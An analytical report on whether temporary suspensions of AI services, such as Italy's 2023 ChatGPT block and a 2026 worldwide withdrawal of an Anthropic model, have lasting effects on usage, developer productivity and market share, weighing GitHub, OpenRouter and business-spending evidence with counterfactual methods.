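# Whether temporary suspensions of AI deployment leave lasting effects

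## What a temporary suspension could show, and the terms needed

A temporary suspension of an AI system is a halt to its use, sale or training that ends or is meant to end. Regulators have ordered suspensions, companies have temporarily withdrawn their own products, and technical faults have interrupted services. A suspension may last hours, days or weeks, during which the people who rely on the system wait, do without it or switch to an alternative.

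Forecasters care about what happens after a suspension because most projections of AI extend recent trends in usage, data centres' electricity demand and model improvement. Anyone who plans power stations around those projections, or who proposes slowing AI down on purpose, needs to know how well the trends hold up when something interrupts them. A suspension allows a before-and-after comparison, as an experiment would, but suspensions don't happen at random and the rest of the industry keeps changing while one lasts.

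### Demand, electricity and capability

Demand for AI can be measured in at least three ways: by spending, by the number of users, and by tokens, the small units of text in which companies count and sell AI use. These measures grow at very different speeds. Outside developers' software calls Google's models through its model interfaces. In a statement that appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said these interfaces were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the rate of a year before. Over the same year, cloud revenue had grown 103% and the whole company's revenue 25%. A suspension could reduce one measure of demand without affecting another. For example, a subscriber who pays the usual monthly fee through a two-week outage adds no tokens during it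 but spends the same amount.

Token counts also depend on which model a service runs. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Tokens rose about sevenfold over the last of those years, but the number of questions people asked did not. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* attributes much of the earlier growth to reasoning models, which work through many internal steps before they answer. One analysis it cites found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. So if a company brings back a suspended service with a newer model, token counts can jump even if people use the service exactly as they did before.

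Who collects the usage data also matters. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a platform that connects users to over 300 models from more than 60 providers, and reports weekly totals of input and output tokens combined. Data from such a platform can show a user switching from one model to another, which a single company's accounts cannot. But the data can't show what people do after they leave the platform, and weekly totals can hide a surge that lasts two or three days.

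Electricity use is easier to define but harder to attribute to one model. A data centre's meter records the whole building's use, and a company that suspends one model can give the same chips other work. The alternative is to multiply the number of missing requests by an estimate of the electricity each one needs. Google estimates that a typical text prompt in its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. The Decoder objects that Google does not make clear whether this covers reasoning models, and that the estimate leaves out image generation, document analysis and web searches by AI agents. This method would probably give too low a figure for heavy users, and it assumes that the chips would sit idle without those requests.

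Benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) and model release dates are evidence of capability, meaning what the models can do. Both provide new data only when a company releases a model, and releases can be months apart. If a release slips by two weeks, a pause is only one of many possible causes.

### Four paths after a pause

To judge a suspension's effect on any of these quantities, one needs the counterfactual, the path the quantity would have followed without the suspension. For example, a service that delivers 100 units a day, with no growth, would deliver 36,500 units in a year. If it stops for 10 days, it loses 1,000 of those units. Deliveries on the other 355 days could follow any of four patterns.

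| Path | Daily use after the pause | Year's total against the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the counterfactual | 100 | −1,000 |
| Snapback, then return | 120 for 10 days, then 100 | −800 |
| Lasting shortfall | 97 | −2,065 |
| Lasting gain | 103 | +65 |

The snapback, a rise above the counterfactual just after the suspension ends, is the path most likely to be noticed on a chart. It makes up 200 units, or 20% of what the service lost. A fall to 97 would be hard to notice, but it leads to a loss of 1,065 units over 355 days, more than the suspension itself, and another 1,095 the following year. A permanent loss of about 2.8% is enough to match the loss from a full 10-day suspension within the first year. The paths can also combine. If use ran at 120 for 10 days and then settled at 97, an observer who stopped looking after two weeks would report a strong recovery and miss the lasting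 loss.

Deferral, which causes a snapback, is activity that people postpone during the suspension and do afterwards, as when a programmer holds a job until the service returns. Displacement is activity that moves to another provider, place or tool during the suspension. Suppose that, of the missing 1,000 units, users make up 200 later, take 500 to a rival during the pause and never do the remaining 300. The service has lost 800 units, but total AI use has fallen by only 300.

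Some of the displaced users may never come back, but the OpenRouter data contain evidence both for and against this. Aubakirova and colleagues found new open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download) winning large volumes within weeks of release, and they infer that users switch easily. If so, users who leave during a pause can easily return. But the researchers also found that certain early groups of users stay with a model far longer than later arrivals, apparently because that model suited their needs at the right moment. A rival that takes in displaced users during a pause could acquire a group like that, and the suspended company would then lose those users permanently without any lasting fall in total demand.

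A change that persists after its temporary cause has gone is called hysteresis. Economists have argued for decades about whether recessions have it, and their positions resemble the four paths fairly closely. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena review the debate in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*. Milton Friedman thought recessions leave the trend in output unchanged. He compared output to a string lightly glued to the underside of a board, which springs back wherever it is plucked down. James Hamilton estimated that a typical recession in the postwar United States permanently lowered output by about 3%. Later work that allowed for a fast rebound after a recession found only a small permanent loss in the United States, but the rebound was very small in other countries. Most rich economies were still below their old trend ten years after the 2008 financial crisis.

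The mechanisms in that literature apply to AI suspensions better than the numbers do. Slumps can do lasting damage because workers miss experience and firms cut research, which temporarily weakens the sources of growth. They can also leave an economy better off if idle resources go into research or weak firms close. Similarly, a suspension could hurt an AI company if customers cancel projects, or help it if idle chips are used for experiments. But a recession lasts many months and affects the whole economy. Ten days without one product give skills little time to fade and investors little reason to change their plans, so a permanent 3% loss would be surprising.

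Recovery after a pause differs from the rebound effect in energy economics, though people may call both "rebound". The rebound effect is the extra use caused by a gain in efficiency, and it can happen without a pause. If a new model needs half the electricity per answer, and the lower price leads people to ask for 50% more answers, electricity use falls to 75% of its old level instead of 50%, so half of the saving is lost. If a company makes its model cheaper to run during a suspension, both may happen at once, and growth caused by the lower price could then be mistaken for recovery.

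### Level effects and growth effects

The example so far held demand flat, which AI demand is not. Take a quantity that triples every year, or grows about 0.3% a day. If a suspension freezes it for 18 days and it then resumes at the same rate, it will stand on every later date where it would otherwise have stood 18 days earlier. Its size relative to the old path is

$$3^{-18/365} \approx 0.947,$$

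so it runs about 5% below. A delay of 11 days leaves it about 3% below. Growth has not changed at all: the quantity still triples each year, on a path parallel to the old one (parallel, that is, on a chart with a logarithmic scale). This is a level effect. The faster the growth, the more the same delay costs, and for a quantity that rises sevenfold a year, as Google's token total did, 18 days means a gap of about 9%.

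A service that restarts at its pre-pause figure is therefore behind where it would have been without the pause.

A growth effect changes the growth rate. If the suspension discourages investment a little and the quantity multiplies by 2.9 a year instead of 3, it will be 3.3% below the old path after one year, almost exactly the gap the 11-day delay would leave. The gap grows to 6.6% after two years and 9.7% after three, while the gap from the delay stays at 3.3%. Someone with only the figure from the end of the first year could not tell the two effects apart.

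For capabilities, it is disputed whether even the delay lasts. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contrasts two simple models of a leading company that stops its larger training runs for a time. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a pause of length *t* puts the company back by *t*, which is a level effect. In the other, the underlying curve of what is possible keeps rising during the pause, and the company climbs back to it after restarting. The second model needs an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as chips that pile up during a pause, that could make later progress unusually fast. The post places the truth somewhere in between, without specifying where. One of its cruxes is how much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a model from a training run of the same size would have been in 2018. If it would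 have been much weaker, then GPT-4's quality came partly from compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, and partly from knowledge. Whether that knowledge keeps accumulating during a pause depends on what researchers are still allowed to do.

### Estimating the path that never happened

The effect of a suspension on any given day is the observed figure minus the counterfactual figure, meaning what the figure would have been without the suspension. The observed figure is in the records, so the whole difficulty lies in estimating the counterfactual, as Abadie (2020) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*. One method is to extend the earlier trend. Abadie considers this effective for large effects in the short run but much less so over longer periods, as other shocks occur.

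Those other shocks are confounds, meaning things that changed at about the same time and could produce the same figures. They are common in AI. For example, use on OpenRouter spikes when companies release important models, which happens often. The system that returns may also differ from the one that was suspended. When Anthropic restored its model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it halved the usage limits and added a new classifier (an automatic filter on requests), as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, describes a phased rollout that the company attributed to unexpectedly high demand. Use after the return was therefore not a clean measure of how much people wanted.

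Difference-in-differences is the most common way to deal with confounds that affect everyone. It compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose two similar services each deliver 100 units a day, and one is suspended. A month after it returns, it delivers 104 units a day and the other delivers 107. The suspended service has grown by 4 units a day, but the other has grown by 7, so the estimated effect of the suspension is a loss of 3 units a day.

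That answer holds only under the conditions set out in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026). The first, known as parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the suspension. The second is that nobody reacts in advance. If users hear of a suspension a week before and leave early, the "before" figure already contains part of the effect. The third is that the suspension does not affect the comparison group. This is the troublesome condition for AI services, because users may move to the comparison service, an effect called displacement. Suppose both services would have reached 105.5, and 1.5 units a day moved from the suspended service to its twin and stayed there. The observed figures are again 104 and 107, and the method again gives a loss of 3. The true loss to the service is 1.5, and total demand has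 not changed.

Most textbook versions of difference-in-differences concern policies that start and stay in force. For treatments that switch on and off, *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes several procedures, one of which assumes "no carryover", meaning that past treatment does not affect later outcomes. Using that procedure to study a suspension would rule out lasting effects before looking at the data. A study of lasting effects needs to cover three periods (running, suspended, running again) and compare the suspended group's third-period figures with what they would have been without the suspension. Some procedures make no assumption about carryover, but their summary figures can be hard to interpret.

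Often no single unaffected case is similar enough to the affected one to serve as a comparison. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several unaffected cases, with weights chosen to match the affected case before the event. Abadie illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. No single country resembled West Germany closely enough, and a plain average of 16 industrialised countries had a markedly lower income per head even before 1990. A weighted average of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands tracked West German income per head closely for the three decades before reunification. After 1990 West Germany fell below this synthetic counterpart, and the gap is the estimated cost of reunification. As a check, Abadie reports the result of dating reunification to 1980 instead. The synthetic counterpart still follows West Germany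 through the 1980s, and the gap still opens around 1990.

The same example shows how spillovers bias the estimate. If reunification also hurt Austria, the blend falls too, and the method understates the damage to West Germany. With AI services, the method would usually overstate the loss, because rivals gain from the suspension. Leaving out every rival that took in users removes the bias but may leave nothing to blend. Even with a good blend, Abadie warns, an effect no larger than the ordinary swings of the series will be indistinguishable from them. A lasting 3% loss in a quantity that triples every year is that small.

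## Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023

In the spring of 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. Because the block came without warning and applied to the whole country, researchers could compare Italians with similar people in neighbouring countries, who kept access. Two teams have done this for programmers, and they disagree about how much Italian programmers lost and whether beginners lost anything.

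### The order and the return

The case began with a data breach on 20 March 2023 that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the fault, according to its final decision on the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The authority's president issued an urgent order on 30 March 2023, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

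The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. Because ChatGPT has to process whatever its users type, OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the immediate withdrawal on Twitter, according to a 1 April update to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Researchers date the block to 31 March or 1 April, but the difference hardly matters for their results because both dates fall before Monday 3 April, the first working day without ChatGPT.

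Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, and offer tools for objecting to that use and for correcting or erasing false personal information. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It also had to show every user in Italy an age check at their first login after service resumed. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement issued on 12 April, confirmed that the authority would suspend the block only once OpenAI had complied. ANSA (2023) and The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reported that OpenAI made ChatGPT accessible in Italy again on 28 April and that the authority acknowledged the changes.

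ChatGPT returned to Italy with a new age check for users under 18. The authority had also told OpenAI to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, telling Italians that the company had probably collected their data for training. Such a campaign could put people off ChatGPT or advertise it, so it could change Italian use in the weeks after the return independently of the pause.

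### Three estimates from GitHub

The studies of programmers all use GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and that records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. The paper is dated 20 April 2023, when the block was still in force, so it does not cover what happened afterwards.

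The paper's abstract reports that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only releases, which are finished, downloadable versions of a program and are rare. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. Total activity and two broader counts of contributions showed no significant change, and users without a listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure. On the next three working days in the data (5, 6 and 11 April), the estimated drop in releases was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. ChatGPT was still unavailable on those days, so the developers had adapted to the suspension rather than recovered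 after it ended.

The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group and covered four working days on either side of the start of the block. It measured whether a user produced any output on a given day, including code commits (saved changes to a project) as well as releases. About 23% of users did so on an average day. The estimated effect of the block on that share was +0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

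Within that average, less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing output rose by 1.9 percentage points, and a measure of how often projects accepted their code rose by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.6%. The gain peaked two days after the block and then shrank. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are a project's listed bugs and tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have hurt beginners more than its answers helped them. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

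Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Of these users, 21,151 were in Italy and the rest were in France and Portugal. They matched the users in Italy with users in the other two countries who had similar profiles and past activity. They measured productivity by the weekly count of new projects, commits and pull requests (proposals to add code to a project). Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% for novices, the newest quarter of accounts, and did not change significantly for more experienced users.

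| Study | Users | Comparison | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | 8,193 | Austria, France | Chance of a release per day, users with an organisation, first 2 working days | −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Chance of any output per day, first 4 working days | All: +3%, not significant. Less experienced: +8%, significant only at the 10% level |
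| Bonabi and colleagues, during the block | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Weekly count of projects, commits and pull requests, 4 weeks | All: −6.4%. Novices: −15.2% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, after the return | 88,022 | France, Portugal | The same count, next 4 weeks | All: −0.7%, not significant. Novices: −8.5%, significant only at the 10% level |

Outside software, Bertomeu and co-authors used the block to study share prices and bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. These measures help show how much investors and traders thought ChatGPT mattered, but they are less useful for judging lasting effects. A share price reflects what investors expect, so it can fall on news of a block and recover on news of its end even if nobody's use of AI has permanently changed.

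### Why the estimates disagree

The gap between 50% and 6.4% is the easiest to explain. Releases are rare, and a developer can put one off for a few days without much trouble. Commits are a routine part of daily programming and make up 90% of the productivity measure that Bonabi and colleagues use for Italy. A short disruption can therefore halve releases for two days while barely changing the weekly total of commits.

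The two teams' findings on beginners are harder to reconcile, because they have opposite signs for the same event on the same website. This may be partly because the teams define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include anyone whose account dates from 2017 or later, which is half of their sample and includes people with six years on GitHub. The novices of Bonabi and colleagues are a smaller and newer group. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main results also record only whether a user produced something on a given day, which would miss a user who stayed active but did less. This explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, because less experienced Italians still did better when Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the amount of output instead.

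Easter probably matters more. Good Friday fell on 7 April, at the end of the block's first working week, so a four-day study of the block also covers the run-up to a holiday. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out the Friday and repeated their analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when Italy had no block. They found no significant effects and took this as reassurance. However, the 2022 estimate for less experienced users was +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.7, close to the 2023 estimate of +1.9. The test is too noisy to rule out that less experienced users in Italy are a little busier than those in neighbouring countries just before Easter.

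Kreitmeir and Raschky's result on accepted code is more reliable than the gain in output, which did not hold up after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. But in the week before the block, the accepted-code measure had dipped by 0.6 points for less experienced Italians relative to the other countries, so some of the later 1.2-point gain could be a return to normal. The finding of no overall effect also depends on allowing Italy and the comparison countries to follow separate trends. Without those trends, Italian users as a whole appear about 5% more likely to produce output during the block, an increase that a ban on a useful tool seems unlikely to have caused.

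Holidays could distort the longer study too. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that productivity was down 7.9% in the first week of the block, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first and last estimates differ significantly from zero, and the last only at the 10% level. The fourth week contains 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, where about four-fifths of the comparison users live. In 2023 it fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians probably took the Monday off. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but not for days that people choose to take off. The estimates for the second and third weeks are closer to what one would expect if developers had largely adapted.

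The teams also disagree about which other tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, so neither was officially on offer during the block. The dated evidence is more convincing. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the programmer types, kept working. If many people had switched to it, the loss should have been smaller in the programming languages that Copilot fully supports. The loss was 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in unsupported ones, which points towards some switching. But the two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, so Bonabi and colleagues conclude that substitution was not substantial.

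The last complication is that few people may have relied on ChatGPT. It was four months old, and Kreitmeir and Raschky noted at the time that no reliable data existed on its spread. None of the GitHub studies has data on who used it, so every estimate averages over people who lost a tool and people who lost nothing. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Taking such a tool away cuts output by about 21%, since 1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21. If losing ChatGPT had the same effect, a 6.4% average loss implies that about 31% of Italian developers depended on it, and a 15.2% loss among novices implies that 74% of them did. That seems high for such a new product. In another experiment they cite, Copilot users took about 56% less time over a single task, and on that figure 27% of novices would be enough. The novice estimate is therefore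 possible only if ChatGPT was very valuable to novices or very widely used among them.

### Evasion

Blocking a country means refusing connections from it. Users can get around the block by making their connection appear to come from another country. A virtual private network (VPN) does this by sending traffic through a server abroad, while Tor, a free anonymity network, passes it through a chain of other computers.

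Kreitmeir and Raschky measured Italian interest in VPNs and Tor against a form of synthetic control built from other European Union countries. On Monday 3 April, the share of Google searches about VPNs, measured on Google's own scale, was 52 percentage points above the counterfactual. The average over the week was about 21 points above. The number of people using Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use did not change. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and these figures cover all internet users, not just programmers, so the share of Italian ChatGPT users who evaded the block is unknown.

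Evasion makes the measured loss smaller than the loss among developers who went without ChatGPT. If half of the affected developers kept their access, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 12.8% among those who lost it. Evasion also takes time, which can itself reduce output. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the two-day drop in releases to developers looking for a way round the block. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, according to the 2024 paper. That would fit the earlier finding that only users with a listed organisation made fewer releases.

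Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by re-estimating their model with only the first week of the block, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then. They found a fall of 8.7%, and concluded from its similarity to their original estimate of 6.4% that evasion had not materially biased their results. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day and faded over the next three, which suggests that people who wanted to evade the block did so quickly. The first week therefore probably included evaders too.

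People who evaded the block kept using ChatGPT, so they had no reason to lose the habit or settle into a substitute. This biases estimates of a suspension's lasting effects downward. If Italian use was normal in June, that might only mean that much of it had never paused. The result would not carry over to a suspension in which a company withdraws a model from everyone, because a VPN would not restore access.

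### After the return

Only Bonabi and colleagues followed developers past 28 April. Over the next four weeks, productivity for developers as a whole was 0.7% below the comparison, with a 95% interval from about 6% below to about 5% above. Productivity therefore appears to have returned to the counterfactual, but the interval also includes a permanent loss or gain of 3%. There is no clear sign that developers caught up on lost work. Four weeks at 6.4% lower productivity add up to about a quarter of a normal week's coding per developer. The central estimate implies that developers had made up none of this by late May, while the favourable end of the interval implies that they had made up about 70%.

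Two other activities rose above their levels before the block. Developers started 9.9% more new projects and did 9.6% more "knowledge sharing", which means reviewing others' code, reporting bugs and taking part in discussions. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the return of ChatGPT freed up time. Deferred work is a poor explanation because neither activity had fallen significantly during the block. Knowledge sharing was also up 3% in the first week after the return, 6% in the second and 21% in the third, whereas a rebound from deferred work should be largest at the start. The third week, 13 to 19 May, included Ascension Day, a Thursday holiday that many people in France extend into a long weekend. Lower activity among French developers that week would appear in the comparison as a rise in Italian activity.

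The best candidate for a lasting effect is the novices' productivity, which was still 8.5% below the comparison in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues describe a "lasting disruption to their workflows", but the statistics are too weak to support that. The 95% interval runs from about 17% below to about 1% above, so it includes a full recovery. The researchers also tested three outcomes for each of three experience groups after the return. If the block had left no lasting effect and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 61% chance of at least one result significant at the 10% level. The three groups' productivity differed significantly during the block (p = 0.03) but not after the return (p = 0.39). The data therefore support the claim that the block itself hit novices harder, but not that they recovered more slowly afterwards.

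A four-week average also hides any change within those weeks. For example, an average shortfall of 8.5% could mean that novices were 16% down in the first week after the return, then 11%, 6% and 1%, which would be a nearly complete recovery. It could also mean that they were 8.5% down in every week, with no recovery. Bonabi and colleagues report weekly figures only for all developers together, and those trend upwards, from 1.3% below the comparison in the first week to 5.8% above in the last. If novices followed a similar course, the shortfall reflects a slow recovery that was still under way when the study window closed on 26 May. That seems more likely than a small permanent loss, though the study doesn't rule one out. Extending the window would be easy because GitHub's public activity is archived, but the comparison would become harder to interpret from mid-July, when Bard and Meta's Llama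 models reached European users.

These studies measured code, not use of ChatGPT, and a programmer's output could return to normal while the programmer used ChatGPT more, less or not at all. They therefore provide no direct estimate of how a suspension affects demand for AI. Even their evidence on code comes from people using the tools of early 2023, when ChatGPT was a chat window beside the programmer's work and Copilot, whose conversational version came out that December, could only complete blocks of code. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to an AI agent would have more to lose from a block like Italy's, but they would also have far more rival services to turn to. So neither the 6.4% nor the quick return to normal reliably predicts the effects of a suspension today.

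## The 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Italy's block affected only one country, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with French ones. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its newest model from all customers worldwide, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The evidence therefore consists of before-and-after figures, mostly from a platform that routes AI traffic and a company that handles business payments. The same figures can look like a loss or a gain depending on which earlier period is used as the baseline.

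### From launch to return

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

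Anthropic received the export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report that researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

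Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Fable's customers therefore went without it for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June.

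Fable 5 returned under different terms of use. Before the order, Anthropic had planned to include it in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June and to charge for it through usage credits from 23 June. After the return, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and credits applied after that. Subscribers' use would therefore probably have dropped on 23 June even without the government's order. A straight-line projection from the launch days would miss that drop and overstate the suspension's effect on use.

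Fable 5 had also been available for little more than three days when it was withdrawn, whereas ChatGPT had been available in Italy for four months. Few people can form habits and few companies can build a model into their products in that time, which limits what Anthropic could lose among existing users. But if the withdrawal kept Fable 5 from gaining one of the loyal early groups that Aubakirova and colleagues describe, the loss would be growth that never happened, which would not appear as a fall in usage.

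### Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis*, an article written soon after Fable's return, gives the most detailed traffic figures. It adds up OpenRouter's daily counts of prompt tokens (the text users send to a model) by company for the four weeks starting on 2 June. The platform's total rose from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 29 trillion in the second and 32 trillion in each of the last two. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, 20.7% in launch week, and then 17.7% and 17.6%. The article concludes that Anthropic's share shrank as the market grew, and that developers had moved to a Chinese rival.

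Multiplying the shares by the totals gives each company's traffic, in trillions of tokens. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent are Chinese companies.

| Company | Week before launch (2–8 June) | Launch week (9–15 June) | Last week of data (23–29 June) | Last week against launch week | Last week against week before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | −5% | +23% |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0% | +2% |
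| Xiaomi | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | +17% | +64% |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 | −20% | +26% |
| Tencent | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | −11% | +4% |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −7% | −7% |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +71% | +76% |
| Whole platform | 24 | 29 | 32 | +10% | +33% |

In the last week of the suspension, Anthropic's traffic was about 5% below launch week and about 23% above the week before the launch. Neither comparison measures the effect of the suspension. Launch week is a poor baseline because people try out a new model and some then go back to what they used before. Fable 5 was also unavailable on three of that week's seven days, 13 to 15 June, which biases the baseline in the opposite direction. The week before the launch avoids both problems, but it leaves out whatever traffic Fable 5 would have added and the platform's growth since then.

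A rough difference-in-differences allows for that growth. The combined traffic of all the other companies rose 36% between the first week and the last. If Anthropic's had risen as fast, it would have reached 6.2 trillion tokens instead of 5.6 trillion, a shortfall of about 10%. This may be an overestimate, because some of the others' growth may be traffic displaced from Anthropic. If all of Anthropic's missing tokens went to other companies on the platform, total traffic would have been the same 32 trillion without the withdrawal. Anthropic would have kept its 19.1% share, or 6.1 trillion, which makes the shortfall 8%.

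Anthropic's 5% fall over two weeks is well within the normal variation on OpenRouter. Compared with launch week, MiniMax's traffic fell 20%, Tencent's 11% and Google's 7%, though none of them had a model suspended. The table also contradicts the article's claim that Anthropic was the only major company missing out on the growth, because Google's traffic shrank and DeepSeek's barely changed.

The weekly figures stop on 29 June and the daily ones on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 came back. They can't show whether users returned, whether deferred work caused a surge in use, or whether any of the displacement lasted. The article still says that the division of the market "has already changed". That may be right, but confirming it would require figures from July and August.

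### GLM-5.2

According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the company that gained most was Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose GLM-5.2 is an open-weight coding model sold at about a tenth of Fable's price. The article says that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 "exactly one day after" the ban. Its own daily table puts the announcement on 16 June, four days after the order. (It also dates Fable's return to 3 July, two days later than Anthropic does.)

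The four-day gap included a working day, Monday 15 June, when Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet arrived. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, handled 50 billion tokens that day, below its usual 63 billion. On Tuesday Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and the two models together handled 262 billion. Their total peaked at 600 billion on Wednesday, then settled at around 330 billion a day until the end of the month. If losing Fable 5 had by itself sent developers to Z.ai, some increase should have appeared on Monday, so the release of GLM-5.2 looks like the main cause of the growth. The suspension could still have amplified it, since developers looking for a replacement would be quicker to try a new model.

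Z.ai's gain of about 1.9 trillion tokens a week is also much too large to have come mostly from Anthropic, since it is roughly six times the drop in Anthropic's traffic since launch week. The article partly acknowledges this, suggesting that Z.ai also took share from DeepSeek and Google. But its claim that Z.ai went from zero to 6.7% of the platform overstates the rise. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, while GLM-5.1 already handled 63 billion tokens a day in the first week, about 1.8% of that week's total. With both models included, Z.ai went from about 1.8% to about 7.2%.

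Token counts also distort estimates of switching, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. The article reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where Opus 4.8 uses 41,000 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. Moving a job from Opus to GLM therefore barely changes the platform's total, while moving it to GPT-5.5 cuts the job's tokens by about 60%.

OpenRouter's total doesn't measure total demand for AI either. It excludes traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, so a customer who lost access to Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and went to OpenRouter to try the alternatives would add to it. The total rose through the suspension, so use of the platform didn't collapse, but it is unknown whether the total would have risen faster with Fable 5 on sale.

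### What American businesses paid for

Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, publishes a monthly index of how many US businesses buy AI. A business counts as an adopter if it makes any payment for an AI product that month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), and the sample covers more than 85,000 businesses. The figures come from Ramp's 2026 reports *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (June), *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (July), *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (August) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (October). September's figures are calculated from the changes reported in the October edition.

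| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 |
| September | about 43.7% | – | about 40.6% | – |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0 |

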